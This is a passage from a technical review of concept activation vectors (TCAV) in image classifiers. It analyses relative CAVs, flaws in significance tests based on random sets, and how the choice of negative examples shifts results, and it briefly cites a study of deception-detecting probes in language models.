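Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, works only with relative vectors and computes them differently. The algorithm finds pairs of activations, one from each concept, that lie close together across the gap between the two sets. Each pair defines a unit vector from the negative example to the positive one. The concept boundary vector is the direction most similar, on average, to these unit vectors. Examples far from the boundary have no influence, so the result depends heavily on which negatives resemble the positives.

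Walker trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and treated each digit as a concept, which gives 90 ordered pairs. In almost all of them, the boundary vector both raised the output for the positive digit and lowered the output for the negative digit more than a trained CAV did. His measure is an average sensitivity, which grows with the length of the vector, so the comparison is fair only if both vectors have the same length. In another test, which avoids this problem, he had to shift the activations less far along the boundary vector than along the trained CAV to make the network reclassify a 0 as a 2.

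Measuring both outputs is useful because a step along a relative vector adds C and removes D. An analyst who looks only at the zebra output can't tell how much each change contributes.

Walker also compared vectors whose positive concept was the digit 0. The boundary vector for 0 against 7 was similar to the one for 0 against 9 but dissimilar to the one for 0 against 6. He suggests that turning a 6 into a 0 requires a different change from turning a 7 into a 0. Some variation is unavoidable. If the means of three digits are equally far apart, the two difference-of-means vectors that share a positive digit have a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

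In a test of what he calls concept algebra, Walker took three digits A, B and C and added v(A,B), the vector comparing A with B, to v(B,C). He counted a success if the sum was more similar to v(A,C) than to the vector comparing A with any other remaining digit. Most combinations succeeded, and boundary vectors succeeded much more often than trained CAVs. He takes this as evidence that boundary vectors represent concepts more coherently.

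For the difference of means, however, the sum equals v(A,C) exactly, whatever the network has learned. If the sum differs from v(A,C) under another estimator, the gap mainly reflects how far that estimator departs from simple subtraction. Analysts who train classifiers therefore need to train the relative CAV directly, because subtracting two CAVs with random negatives may not produce it.

In a vision transformer, Walker found fewer boundary pairs in later layers, so each boundary vector there depended on fewer examples. This is a practical weakness, but he reports that the vectors still represented the relationship between the concepts.

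### Thousands of alternatives

*ConEx* extends the idea from a few chosen concepts to every concept that an automatic search finds. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds the matching regions in images. The method keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and pass a test of how well they cover the object. This leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each CAV is the difference between the means of 100 regions that show the concept and 100 regions that show other concepts, from randomly selected classes.

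With so many alternatives, the negatives are more like a random pool of object parts than a rival concept. A high score for "yellow beak" would be relative to object parts in general, not to black beaks. These negatives are still better than random photographs in one respect, because the same model cut both the positives and the negatives out of images.

*ConEx* also describes an optional filter, which excludes a negative concept if its mean activation is too similar to that of the target. The paper reports consistently better concept quality with the filter but gives no figures. One of its quality measures is the cosine between the CAV and the activations of new examples of the concept, and the filter would tend to raise this measure automatically. If the two means have the same length and a cosine of c, the cosine between the CAV and the positive mean is

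√((1 − c)/2)

Lowering c from 0.8 to 0.5 raises this from 0.32 to 0.50. Despite the improvement, the CAV may have become less specific. If the filter removes black and orange beaks from the negatives, the "yellow beak" CAV will contain more of what all beaks share. An analyst who wants to know whether yellow matters should keep beaks of other colors in the negatives and remove everything else.

### When to use a relative comparison

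A relative CAV is the right choice when the concepts are alternatives and the analyst wants to know which one the network favours. Examples include different colours of the same object, different textures of the same surface, and regular and irregular vessels. The example sets should differ only in the concept.

A relative CAV is the wrong choice for finding out whether a concept matters at all. Random negatives, or images labelled as lacking the concept, suit that question better. Relative CAVs are also hard to interpret when the concepts can occur together. The earlier version suggests testing whether a network used gender more than "wearing scrubs" to recognise doctors. A CAV for women against scrubs would point towards femininity and away from scrubs, although many doctors are women in scrubs. Separate comparisons of women with men, and of scrubs with other clothes, would be easier to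 interpret.

Even with suitable alternatives, the result depends on how strongly the examples show each concept. In the zebra example, stripes had a sensitivity of 5 against random images and zigzags had 3. If the whole 5 comes from stripes, using pictures with stripes half as strong would reduce it to 2.5. Both textures would still score 1 against random images, but against each other, zigzags would now score 1 and stripes 0. Before concluding from such a score that the model is more sensitive to one pattern, an analyst should check that both sets of examples have similar contrast and that the patterns fill a similar share of the frame.

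Analysts who use the difference of means don't have to choose one set of alternatives in advance. For each photograph, they can compute g · m for every concept set and for one random set, then compare any two sets by subtracting one value from the other. With ten concepts and a random set, eleven values per photograph are enough for all 45 comparisons between two concepts and the ten comparisons with random images.

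## Drawing the random sets for the significance test

A linear classifier will find a direction between any two sets of images, even two sets drawn at random from the same pool. A CAV trained on two such random sets is meaningless, but it still produces a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore added a significance test to screen out these results, and later researchers and software have made important changes to it.

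### Five versions of the test

Kim and colleagues retrain the concept vector about 500 times with the same positive set, reasoning that a meaningful concept should score consistently across runs. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from a null score of 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which they set at two.

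The TCAV software's reporting function, `plot_results()`, instead compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs in the same layer, using a two-sample t-test with a threshold of 0.05 and no correction for multiple tests. The default is 100 random experiments. The function identifies random concepts by name and treats every score as a separate observation, regardless of how the analyst paired the sets. Li describes an example from the software's repository that uses only 10 random sets of 50 images each. He suggests non-parametric tests as an alternative to the t-test, and a Bonferroni correction based on the number of concepts tested.

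Captum's tutorial draws four random sets of 120 images and trains a CAV for stripes against each. It also trains CAVs for the first random set against each of the other three, but its t-test for stripes doesn't use these random CAVs. The test compares the four stripes scores with the four scores for the negatives in the same CAVs. Each negative score is 1 minus the corresponding stripes score.

Nicolson and colleagues train random CAVs on pairs of random sets. They compare the scores of these CAVs with those of the concept's CAVs, usually 30, using Welch's t-test with a significance threshold of 0.01. This test allows the two groups to have different variances. They use the mean score of the random CAVs as the null score and report that it is often very close to 0.5.

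*Robust Semantic Interpretability* replaces the t-test with a permutation test. The test shuffles the images' concept labels, retrains the CAV on them, and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of retrained CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's.

| Procedure | Baseline | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A fixed score of 0.5 | One-sample t-test |
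| *def plot_results()* | Random CAVs | Two-sample t-test at 0.05 |
| Captum | 1 minus each of the concept's own scores | Two-sample t-test at 0.05 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | CAVs from pairs of random sets | Welch's t-test at 0.01 |
| *Robust Semantic Interpretability* | CAVs from shuffled labels | Permutation test at 0.05, with Bonferroni correction |

Captum's version amounts to a test against 0.5 that counts each score twice. Let T be the mean of R scores and s their standard deviation. A one-sample test uses

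t = √R (T − 0.5)/s

and Captum's t is √2 times as large. It also uses 2R − 2 degrees of freedom instead of R − 1, which lowers the bar further. With four independent, normally distributed scores centred on 0.5, Captum's test would report a significant result about 18% of the time instead of 5%. This makes no difference to stripes and zebra, where the scores are close to 1, but it could for a weaker concept.

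### The 100% false positive rate

The strongest evidence against the t-test comes from *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, which tested TCAV on concepts that should not matter to the class. The paper paired textures with great white shark and colours with apron. To avoid hand-picking, it used the first class in ImageNet's label order that seemed unrelated to the concept. It tested five layers of GoogLeNet and counted every significant result as a false positive. TCAV with its t-test gave a false positive in every test.

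Their own method, RCAV, gave 13% for textures and 5% for colours, and 0% for both after the Bonferroni correction. RCAV also changes the score, though. It takes a sizeable step along the CAV and measures the change in the class's probability, where TCAV uses the gradient. To separate the two changes, the researchers combined each score with three tests on the shark images, without the correction:

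| Test | False positives with RCAV's score | False positives with TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with uniformly random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The t-test fails with either score, so the test itself is a large part of the problem. The researchers explain that scores from shuffled labels aren't normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary.

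These percentages seem to come from only 15 texture tests (stripes, dots and zigzags in five layers) and 20 colour tests (four colours in five layers), so 13% would be two results out of 15. The tests aren't independent, because each CAV used the other textures or colours as negatives. If the Bonferroni correction covered 15 tests, a texture could pass only if at most one of the 500 shuffled CAVs matched its score. Such a strict test produces few false positives but can miss real effects.

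The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know whether GoogLeNet ignores texture in sharks or colour in aprons, so TCAV's remaining 60% under the permutation test may include real effects. The correct answer would be known for an untrained network, but they point out that CAVs are often less accurate there, so a low false positive rate might not carry over to a trained one.

The t-test is still in use, and Wenkmann and Garreau describe it as the last step of TCAV. Its results aren't always significant. In their melanoma study, Nicolson and colleagues used random CAVs and the stricter threshold, and they often found no significant effect for confounders such as rulers. However, this doesn't show how often their version of the test gives false positives.

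The following subsections explain why the draw of random images matters so much. Their calculations for the difference of means are illustrations, not experimental results, and assume roughly normal sampling error.

### Repeated runs share the positives

Suppose the "concept" is just n images drawn at random from the pool, and each run compares them with N new images from the same pool. For one zebra photograph, the sensitivity in run r is

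g · m+ − g · m−(r)

The negatives change from run to run, but g · m+ stays the same. If g · x has variance σ² across the pool, the fixed term contributes σ²/n to the variance and the changing term contributes σ²/N. The correlation between the sensitivities in two runs is therefore

(σ²/n) / (σ²/n + σ²/N) = N/(N + n)

This is 0.5 with sets of equal size and 0.91 with 50 positives and 500 negatives. Using more negatives makes a CAV more stable, but it also makes a meaningless positive set look more consistent.

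A t-test treats the runs as independent, so it mistakes this consistency for evidence. The effect is easiest to calculate in a layer where every photograph has the same gradient and each run scores either 0 or 1. With equal sets, the average score of a meaningless positive set over very many runs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A t-test against 0.5 would then give these false positive rates:

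| Number of runs | Meaningless sets that pass at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36% |
| 30 | 65% |
| 500 | 91% |

More runs make the problem worse because they give a more precise average for one arbitrary set of positives, and that average is almost never exactly 0.5. Extra negatives also make the scores more extreme. With 50 positives and 500 negatives per run, about 60% of meaningless sets would average below 0.05 or above 0.95.

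Nicolson and colleagues avoid layers where all inputs have the same gradient. In earlier layers the photographs have different gradients, so their signs don't all flip together and the scores are less extreme. But the fixed term is still part of every photograph's sensitivity, and the runs remain correlated.

Replacing 0.5 with the scores of random CAVs doesn't solve this. The test then compares the average score for one particular positive set with the average for pairs in which both sets vary. These averages often differ even when the positive set is meaningless, for the same reason as before.

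The remedy is to draw many random positive sets of the same size as the concept set, run each one against the same batches of negatives, and record its average score. The analyst can then compare the concept's average, as a single value, with the random sets' averages. Correlation between runs does not distort this comparison, because it affects the concept and the baseline equally.

This comparison is much harder to pass. In the same-gradient layer with equal sets and 20 runs, nearly 10% of meaningless sets would score 0 in every run or 1 in every run, so a concept that scores 1 in all 20 would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

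### Random pairs overlap

Random CAVs have a similar problem if they share images. Let m_i be the mean activation of random set i, so that the random CAV for sets i and j is

v(i,j) = m_i − m_j

As with relative CAVs, swapping the order reverses the vector, so v(j,i) = −v(i,j). Including both orders therefore gives a null score of exactly 0.5 for any network and any pool, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. This result can't confirm that 0.5 is the right baseline, because the subtraction guarantees it.

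Vectors around a triangle of sets also cancel:

v(1,2) + v(2,3) + v(3,1) = 0

With three random sets, the vectors for any two pairs determine the vector for the third. Thirty sets form 435 pairs, but the 435 vectors are all differences between the same 30 means, so at most 29 are linearly independent. If the analyst uses each pair once, always subtracting the later set from the earlier one, the variance of the average sensitivity is (R + 1)/3 times what a test for independent observations assumes, where R is the number of sets. For 30 sets this ratio is about 10, so the test understates the standard error by a factor of 3.2.

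In Captum's example, all three random CAVs have the same positive set, random_0, so any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, as in the calculation for a meaningless concept. The tutorial reports a much higher p-value for these pairs than for stripes and concludes that it can't reject the null hypothesis. With hundreds of random sets instead of four, random_0 would probably come out as significant under the same layout.

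Using each random set only once removes the overlap, so 60 sets give 30 independent random CAVs. Keeping these sets separate from the concept's negatives also prevents an unusual set from shifting both the concept scores and the baseline.

### The pool determines the spread of the null

A random CAV is the difference between the means of two samples from a pool, so it tends to point along the directions in which that pool varies most. If each sample has N images and the pool has covariance S, the covariance of the random CAVs is 2S/N. In a pool of varied photographs, many random CAVs will partly separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones, or animals from objects. In a pool of skin images, they may separate pale skin from dark skin, or one camera from another.

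Changing the pool can greatly affect how far individual random scores fall from their average. The average usually stays near 0.5, because either random set could have been the positive one.

A layer might have two activations, with a gradient of (1, 1) for half of the zebra photographs and (1, −1) for the other half. If the random images differ only in the first activation, every random CAV points along it, so all the photographs have sensitivities of the same sign and each random CAV scores either 0 or 1. If the random images differ only in the second activation, half of the photographs have a positive sensitivity and half a negative one, so every random CAV scores 0.5.

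If the concept's CAV is (2, 1), the sensitivities are 3 and 1, and the TCAV score is 1. This score is ordinary under the null from the first pool but far outside the null from the second. The two nulls have the same mean, so reporting the mean alone would hide the difference.

Uniformly random directions aren't a good substitute for random sets because they don't reflect how real activations vary. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, they produced more false positives than shuffled labels did, with both scores.

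The mean can also move away from 0.5. An input with zero sensitivity counts as non-positive, so if a share z of the class's inputs have zero sensitivity under every CAV, random CAVs average

(1 − z)/2

With z = 0.2, the null score is 0.4. Testing against 0.5 could then lead to the false conclusion that a concept with no effect lowers the class output. Comparing the concept's score with scores computed from random sets avoids this error.

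*Robust Semantic Interpretability* recommends choosing, from several possible concept sets, the one whose shuffled scores vary least, which makes real effects easier to detect. This is reasonable if the analyst chooses before seeing the concept's actual score. An analyst who tries several pools or concept sets and reports the one that reaches significance has run several tests and needs to correct for all of them.

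### Random sets are less alike than concept sets

Even a correct comparison with random sets has a basic mismatch, because striped images resemble one another and random images don't. Averaging 50 random images cancels most of their differences, so the mean stays close to the pool's mean. The mean of 50 pictures of computer keyboards is still distinctly keyboard-like.

Suppose keyboards are unrelated to zebras in any way that matters to the analyst, but their mean lies 0.3σ from the pool's mean along the gradient. With 50 random negatives per run, the sensitivity has the same sign in about 98% of runs. Even after drawing many random positive sets, the analyst would still report a significant effect at the 0.05 level, because only about 3% of random sets of 50 images would have means as far from the pool's mean as the keyboards' mean is.

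Moving from average photographs towards keyboards does change the zebra output, so the effect isn't exactly an error. But almost any group of similar images will have some offset, and with enough examples even a tiny offset becomes statistically significant. Beating random sets therefore shows that the positives have something in common that affects the zebra output, but not that stripes matter more to that output than keyboards do.

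Shuffling the labels solves only part of this problem. Each shuffle produces a new positive set, so the positives are no longer fixed. With 50 striped and 50 random images, a shuffled positive set usually contains between 20 and 30 striped ones, so both sets are mixtures. A significant result then means the original division between the sets matters to the output. If the striped images are also close-ups and the negatives aren't, framing alone could produce that result. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* reduces this risk by comparing textures with other textures, so its shuffled sets all contain the same kind of picture.

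Shuffled labels also can't help with the TCAV score in a layer where all inputs have the same gradient. Every CAV there scores 0 or 1, which are equally far from 0.5, so every shuffled CAV matches the concept and the p-value is always 1. The average sensitivity does work in that layer, provided the analyst doesn't scale the CAVs to length 1. For the difference of means it equals

ḡ · m+ − ḡ · m−

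where ḡ is the class's average gradient. The analyst can compute the single number ḡ · x for each image and shuffle the labels on those numbers, with no retraining.

To test whether a concept stands out, the analyst needs to compare it with other sets that are just as coherent. For stripes, these could be other textures from Broden, with the same number of images and the same framing, each tested against the same random negatives. If stripes have a higher average sensitivity than each of 39 other textures, the one-sided p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. Close-up framing could give all 40 textures a TCAV score of 1, but its shared contribution doesn't affect the ranking by average sensitivity.

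The weakness of this baseline is that someone has to decide which concepts are irrelevant. If zigzags also raise the zebra output, including them makes stripes look less exceptional. The ranking also depends on how strongly each set shows its texture. The 0.025 is therefore best read as a rank within a stated list of textures, and the analyst should fix that list before computing any scores.

The shark and apron tests keep the concept and change the class instead. The analyst doesn't have to find dozens of comparable image sets, but still has to judge which classes are unrelated. If stripes test as significant for most unrelated classes, a significant result for zebras is weak evidence.

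### A workable procedure

The following procedure uses the difference of means, which takes little computation for each extra set. Using a trained classifier instead would require training 3,980 extra classifiers, one for each of the 199 random positive sets in each of 20 runs.

1. Choose the concept set, the pool, the layers and the set sizes before looking at any scores. Remove duplicates and the class's test images from the pool.

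2. Draw 20 separate batches of negatives. Compute the concept's TCAV score against each batch and take the average. Don't use the t-test on these 20 scores, because they share their positives.

3. Draw at least 199 random positive sets from the same pool, each the same size as the concept set, and keep them separate from the negatives. Score each one against the same 20 batches and average its scores. At 50 images per set this takes about 10,000 images.

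4. Take the median of the random sets' averages as the null score. Count how many random sets lie at least as far from it as the concept does, and calculate

   p = (1 + count) / (1 + number of random sets)

5. Correct for every combination of concept, class and layer tested. Three concepts in five layers make 15 tests, so a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 requires p to be 0.0033 or lower. The smallest possible p-value with 199 random sets is 0.005, so the analyst would need at least 299. To save time, the analyst can stop testing a concept as soon as enough random sets have matched it to rule out significance, as *Robust Semantic Interpretability* does with its shuffles.

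6. If the negatives are a named concept or images labelled as lacking the concept, replace steps 3 and 4 with shuffled labels. Random images from a general pool would answer a different question from the one the CAV poses. Compare the concept's score from its full sets with scores from single shuffles of the same sets, so that both sides of the comparison involve one CAV.

7. Rank the concept's average sensitivity among coherent sets of the same size and type, such as other textures. If it falls in the middle, report that the network responds to the images but that the concept doesn't stand out from its alternatives.

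8. Report the null's spread as well as its centre, for example as the range that contains 95% of the random averages. In a layer where all inputs have the same gradient, use the average sensitivity throughout instead of the TCAV score.

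## Checking whether a conclusion survives a change of negatives

A concept can pass every step of that procedure even when its score is due to the pool of negatives, because the concept set and the random sets are all compared against the same pool. To check for this, the analyst has to repeat the procedure with a different pool.

### What happened when researchers changed the negatives

Few studies have kept the positives, the network and the layer fixed while replacing one kind of negatives with another. Nicolson and colleagues did so in their melanoma study, and the TCAV scores barely changed. In Captum's tutorial, stripes score high for zebra against both random photographs and other textures. The closest case to a reversal is in the earlier version of the TCAV paper. A lace-like texture scored high for zebra, and the researchers filtered out that score by testing the texture against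 random images. One texture and one class are far too few to estimate how often conclusions change.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the positives as well as the negatives. The experiment used a ResNet18 scene classifier and two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal, both parts of Broden, and trained a CAV on each collection for each of 32 concepts. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08 (0.078 in the text, 0.087 in the accompanying table), although both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Among five concepts picked at random, the cosine ranged from 0.27 for ceilings to −0.02 for rocks.

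Switching collections changes the pictures of ceilings as well as the pictures without them, so the difference can't be attributed to the negatives alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it comes from differences between the collections, such as how often a concept appears. Dogs are in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Their other example, chairs, is less convincing because the rates are similar, at 13.5% and 16.7%. The comparison between collections also measures vectors rather than TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that any conclusion about a class would have changed.

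Later work on language models suggests the same thing, with a similar limitation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examines linear probes that detect deception from a model's activations. The probes learn from a pair of instructions, one honest and one dishonest. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the choice of training data, such as scientific or historical facts, explained 2.5%.

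Subtraction would produce this pattern if the same kind of facts appears under both instructions, because the facts would largely cancel, leaving the difference between the instructions. But a new instruction pair changes both the positive and the negative examples, and the researchers measured how well the probes detect deception, not the sensitivity of an output.

### How far a manipulated vector can move the scores

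In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues examined how severe the problem could get. When a CAV is computed as a difference of means, adding negatives from the same pool makes it vary less between samples, but the pool's mean is still subtracted in full, so the CAV depends on the choice of pool.

To illustrate the risk, they used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took three classes at one layer, chose a sign to avoid for each class, and altered the CAV directly so that as few sensitivities as possible had that sign. By choosing different signs, they could shift the sensitivities, and therefore the TCAV scores, in different directions without changing the network.

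Schnoor and colleagues present this as a worst case and leave a general study of robustness to later work. They changed the vector directly rather than the negative images, and there may be no set of real images that produces the altered vector. A difference-of-means CAV v is possible only if m+ − v is the average activation of some set of images.

Reversing one sensitivity is much easier. It requires only one set of images whose average g · x is higher than the positives' and another whose average is lower, and both probably exist for most concepts. The existence of a negative set that reverses a score is therefore weak evidence against the score, unless the analyst could have justified using that set.

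### The gap between two pools

For the difference of means, one equation shows what a change of pool does. Let m_A and m_B be the mean activations of pools A and B. With the same positives, the sensitivities of one photograph are

S(A) = g · m+ − g · m_A

S(B) = g · m+ − g · m_B

Subtracting the first from the second gives

S(B) = S(A) + g · (m_A − m_B)

The last term is the pool gap. If it has the opposite sign to S(A) and a larger magnitude, the sensitivity changes sign. The class output then responds more to the difference between the two pools than to the difference between the concept and pool A.

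Suppose pool A contains ordinary photographs, pool B contains textures without stripes, and the class has only five zebra photographs:

| Photograph | S(A) | Pool gap | S(B) | Does the sign change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | Yes |

The sensitivity changes sign for three of the five photographs, but the TCAV score only falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The mean sensitivity is 0.56 against pool A and the mean gap is −0.38, so an analyst who looked only at averages would also miss the sign changes and conclude that the result survives the change of negatives. The gap therefore has to be computed for each photograph.

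The pool gap doesn't depend on m+, so it is the same for stripes, dots and zigzags. An analyst who tests ten textures on the same class needs to compute it only once per photograph for each pair of pools. If a texture's sensitivity against pool A is larger in absolute value than the gap, the sensitivity keeps its sign when the analyst switches to the other pool.

The same numbers show how much a pool's make-up would have to change to reverse a sign. If a share p of the negatives comes from B and the rest from A, the sensitivity is S(A) plus p times the gap, which reaches zero at

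p = S(A) / (S(A) − S(B))

For photograph 2 this is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, so adding a few textures to a pool of ordinary photographs won't reverse the sign, but replacing the photographs with textures will.

A gap estimated from a few images may be mostly noise. Its variance is

(variance of g · x in A)/N_A + (variance of g · x in B)/N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of images drawn from each pool. The positives add nothing, because their sampling error cancels. Suppose that g · x has a standard deviation of 2 in both pools for photograph 2. With 50 images from each pool, the gap of −0.7 has a standard error of 0.4, so it could easily be chance. With 400 from each, the standard error is 0.14 and the gap is clearly real.

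The standard error differs between photographs because each has its own gradient. For this reason, Schnoor and colleagues recommend in *α-TCAV* dividing each sensitivity by its own standard deviation, and they warn that variation across a class's inputs doesn't measure the noise in the CAV. The same applies to the gap.

The equation requires CAVs at their original lengths. It also holds approximately for ridge regression, a linear classifier fitted by least squares with a penalty on the vector's length. Schnoor and colleagues show that with sets of equal size and a large penalty, ridge regression gives roughly half the difference of means, so the sensitivities and the gap shrink together. For an SVM or a lightly penalised logistic regression, the analyst has to retrain against each pool, because changing the negatives also changes the weights on the positives.

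### Setting up the check

1. Fix the positives (at least 60, as Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend), the network, the layer, the class's test photographs and the estimator. Set aside some further positives for testing.

2. Choose at least three pools. Before computing any scores, write down the comparison that each pool makes and why it is reasonable.

3. Draw several separate batches of negatives from each pool, all of the same size, and set aside test images from each pool. Train one CAV per batch.

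4. Compare the CAVs within each pool and between pools, using their cosines.

5. Test each CAV on the pools that it wasn't trained on.

6. Rank a separate collection of images along each CAV, and look at the highest and lowest.

7. Compare the signs of the sensitivities, one photograph at a time.

For stripes and zebras, the pools could be ordinary ImageNet photographs without zebras, close-up crops of those photographs, and Broden textures without stripes. Three batches of ordinary ImageNet photographs would count as only one pool. A CAV trained against the first pool reflects stripes, close-up framing and everything else that separates a texture picture from a photograph. Using the second pool removes much of the framing from the CAV, and using the third also removes what textures have in common. If the score changes between the first and second pools but not between the second and third,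 framing is the likely cause.

At least one pool of negatives should resemble the images the network normally sees. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using data distributed similarly to the network's training data, and Nicolson and colleagues use random images from that distribution as negatives in their standard set-up. Schnoor and colleagues also allow random noise as a source of non-concept examples and use it in an experiment on the concept "blue", but noise is harder to justify because a CAV trained against it also captures everything else that distinguishes the blue examples from noise.

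Merging the three pools into one can hide differences that comparing them would reveal. If each pool contributes equally, the merged pool's sensitivity is the average of the three separate sensitivities, so a strong positive result and a strong negative one can produce a value near zero.

### Reading the cosines

A cosine of 0.45 between CAVs from two pools could mean that the pools give different directions, or only that each CAV is noisy. The cosines within each pool help to separate these explanations. For CAVs trained on separate batches,

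corrected cosine ≈ (cosine between A and B) / √(cosine within A × cosine within B)

Dividing the cosine between the two pools' CAVs by the geometric mean of the within-pool cosines estimates what it would be without sampling noise in the negatives. For example, suppose CAVs from different batches of A have an average cosine of 0.8, those from B have 0.6, and the cosine between the pools is 0.45. The corrected cosine is 0.45/0.69, or about 0.65, so the pools do give different directions, but they differ less than the raw cosine suggests. The correction applies to CAVs computed as a difference of means, and it becomes unreliable when the within-pool cosines are close to zero.

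The correction also shows why the average cosine of 0.08 between ADE20k and Pascal CAVs needs a baseline. If CAVs from separate samples of the same collection had a cosine of 0.19, as Schmalwasser and colleagues found for SVMs in one layer of a different network, the corrected value would be about 0.42. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained on thousands of images, so their CAVs were probably more stable, and the corrected value is probably closer to 0.08.

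Drawing more negatives raises the cosines between CAVs from the same pool, but it doesn't make CAVs from different pools align. This is because each pool's CAVs converge to that pool's own limit, as Wenkmann and Garreau's theory predicts.

A result can survive a change of negatives even if the cosine between the old and new CAVs is low, because the part of the CAV that changed may be at right angles to the gradient.

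### Testing on a pool that the CAV has not seen

A CAV that represents stripes should separate striped images from any pool of images without stripes. In the three-activation example, training against random photographs gave the CAV (2, 4, −1). Average scores along it are 22 for striped swatches, 1 for photographs and 16 for swatches of other textures. With a threshold of 11.5, halfway between the stripes and the photographs, the classifier would label most of the other textures as striped.

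The threshold exaggerates the failure, though, because TCAV uses only the direction. AUC avoids this problem, since it depends only on how the images rank. If the activations are normally distributed with the variances used earlier (1 for stripes, 4 for close-up and 4 for animal), the AUCs are:

| Negatives used in training | Stripes vs photographs | Stripes vs other textures |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 0.96 | 0.69 |
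| Other textures | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An analyst who tested the first CAV only on new photographs would see 0.96 and have no reason to suspect a problem. The drop to 0.69 shows that much of its success came from framing, which stripes share with the other textures. The second CAV does well on both pools, even though it wasn't trained on the photographs.

Schnoor and colleagues use a similar normal approximation to predict how accurately a CAV classifies images. For the concept "blue", the predictions closely matched the test results in several layers of their ResNet-18. An analyst can compute the AUC directly from the test images, without the approximation.

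A CAV can have a high AUC on every pool of negatives and still give the wrong sign for the concept's effect on the class, because it may contain a small unwanted component that barely affects the ranking of examples but strongly affects the class output.

### Looking at the highest and lowest images

Ranking images can reveal what the unwanted component is. The CAV (2, 4, −1) ranks a plain close-up with activations (0, 6, 0) above an ordinary photograph of a striped awning with activations (3, 0, 0), because the close-up gets a value of 24 and the awning gets 6. With the texture-trained CAV (3, 0, 0), the awning gets 9 and the close-up gets 0.

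The images for this step should be varied and come from outside the training sets. An analyst could take the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring images for each CAV, mix the lists, and ask someone who doesn't know which CAV produced which list to note what each image shows. If the highest-scoring images for every pool of negatives have stripes and little else in common, the CAVs probably agree on the concept. If one list is full of unstriped cloth, the analyst knows to match the negatives to the concept images on cloth.

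The lowest-ranked images deserve as much attention as the highest-ranked ones because they show what the CAV points away from, which is easy to forget when the vector is called "stripes".

### Comparing the signs

Finally, the analyst can group the class's photographs by whether their sensitivity is positive against every pool, negative against every pool, or changes sign between pools. In the table of five zebra photographs, two are positive against both pools, none is negative against both, and three change sign. The analyst can report that stripes raise the zebra output for at least 40% of the photographs, whichever of the two pools is used. The scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would support stronger claims, but each applies to only one pool.

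Photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero relative to its standard error belong in a separate group. The sign of that sensitivity may change between two batches of negatives from the same pool, so a change between pools is weak evidence that the choice of pool matters.

The significance test from the previous section applies to each pool separately. If an analyst claims an effect only when it is significant in the same direction against all three pools, they don't need a further correction for using three, because each extra pool makes the claim harder to establish.

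There is no agreed cut-off for how similar the results must be. A drop in score from 0.95 to 0.85 supports the same conclusion for most purposes, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 reverses it. The result applies only to the pools of negatives that were tested.

### What to report when the pools disagree

Suppose stripes score 0.9 for zebra when the negatives are other textures and 0.3 when they are ordinary photographs. Both scores are correct because they measure different changes. Moving from other textures towards stripes raises the zebra output for most zebra photographs, while moving from ordinary photographs towards striped swatches lowers it for most of them. A claim should therefore name the comparison, as in "the network favours stripes over other textures for zebra".

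Walker's method uses only vectors between two named concepts. He describes each vector as representing the relationship between the two. Any CAV can be described this way, as representing the relationship between its positive and negative examples, even when the negatives are random photographs.

If the analyst needs a single answer, they should choose the pool of negatives that fits the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether a zebra classifier relies on coat pattern should compare stripes with other coat patterns. Someone who worries that rulers raise a melanoma score should compare skin images that have rulers with similar ones that don't. Photographs of landscapes don't belong among the negatives in either case, even if they are easy to collect. The analyst should choose the pool before seeing the scores, or else report the scores from every pool.

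*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests an analogous problem in vision-language models. The models see one picture that shows a concept and a few that don't, then have to identify the concept in new pictures. If the positive picture is, for example, a camel with a certain texture and pattern, it can't show by itself whether the concept is the shape, the texture or the pattern. The models scored at most 0.58 with only the positive or only the negatives, and improved only when they had both.

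Some of the negatives in that study differ from the positive only in the concept, so a single one rules out both alternatives. Others rule out only one, and the model has to combine them. Negatives that each rule out one alternative are less useful for a difference of means, because it averages the negatives rather than using each one to eliminate an alternative, as a person would. If all the positives are close-ups, and the negatives are half close-ups of other textures and half ordinary photographs, half of the framing difference remains in the CAV. To remove all of it, the negatives have to match the positives' framing, either individually or on average.

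### Averaging only the positives

Some methods avoid the choice of negatives, but they still measure the concept against something.

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, computed CAVs from positive examples alone. They trained abusive-language classifiers on data collected before the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifiers performed fairly well on openly abusive anti-Asian posts from the pandemic, but poorly on subtler ones such as "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china". To explain the difference, they defined explicit and implicit abuse with small sets of example texts, and computed each CAV as the average activation of a random selection of those examples.

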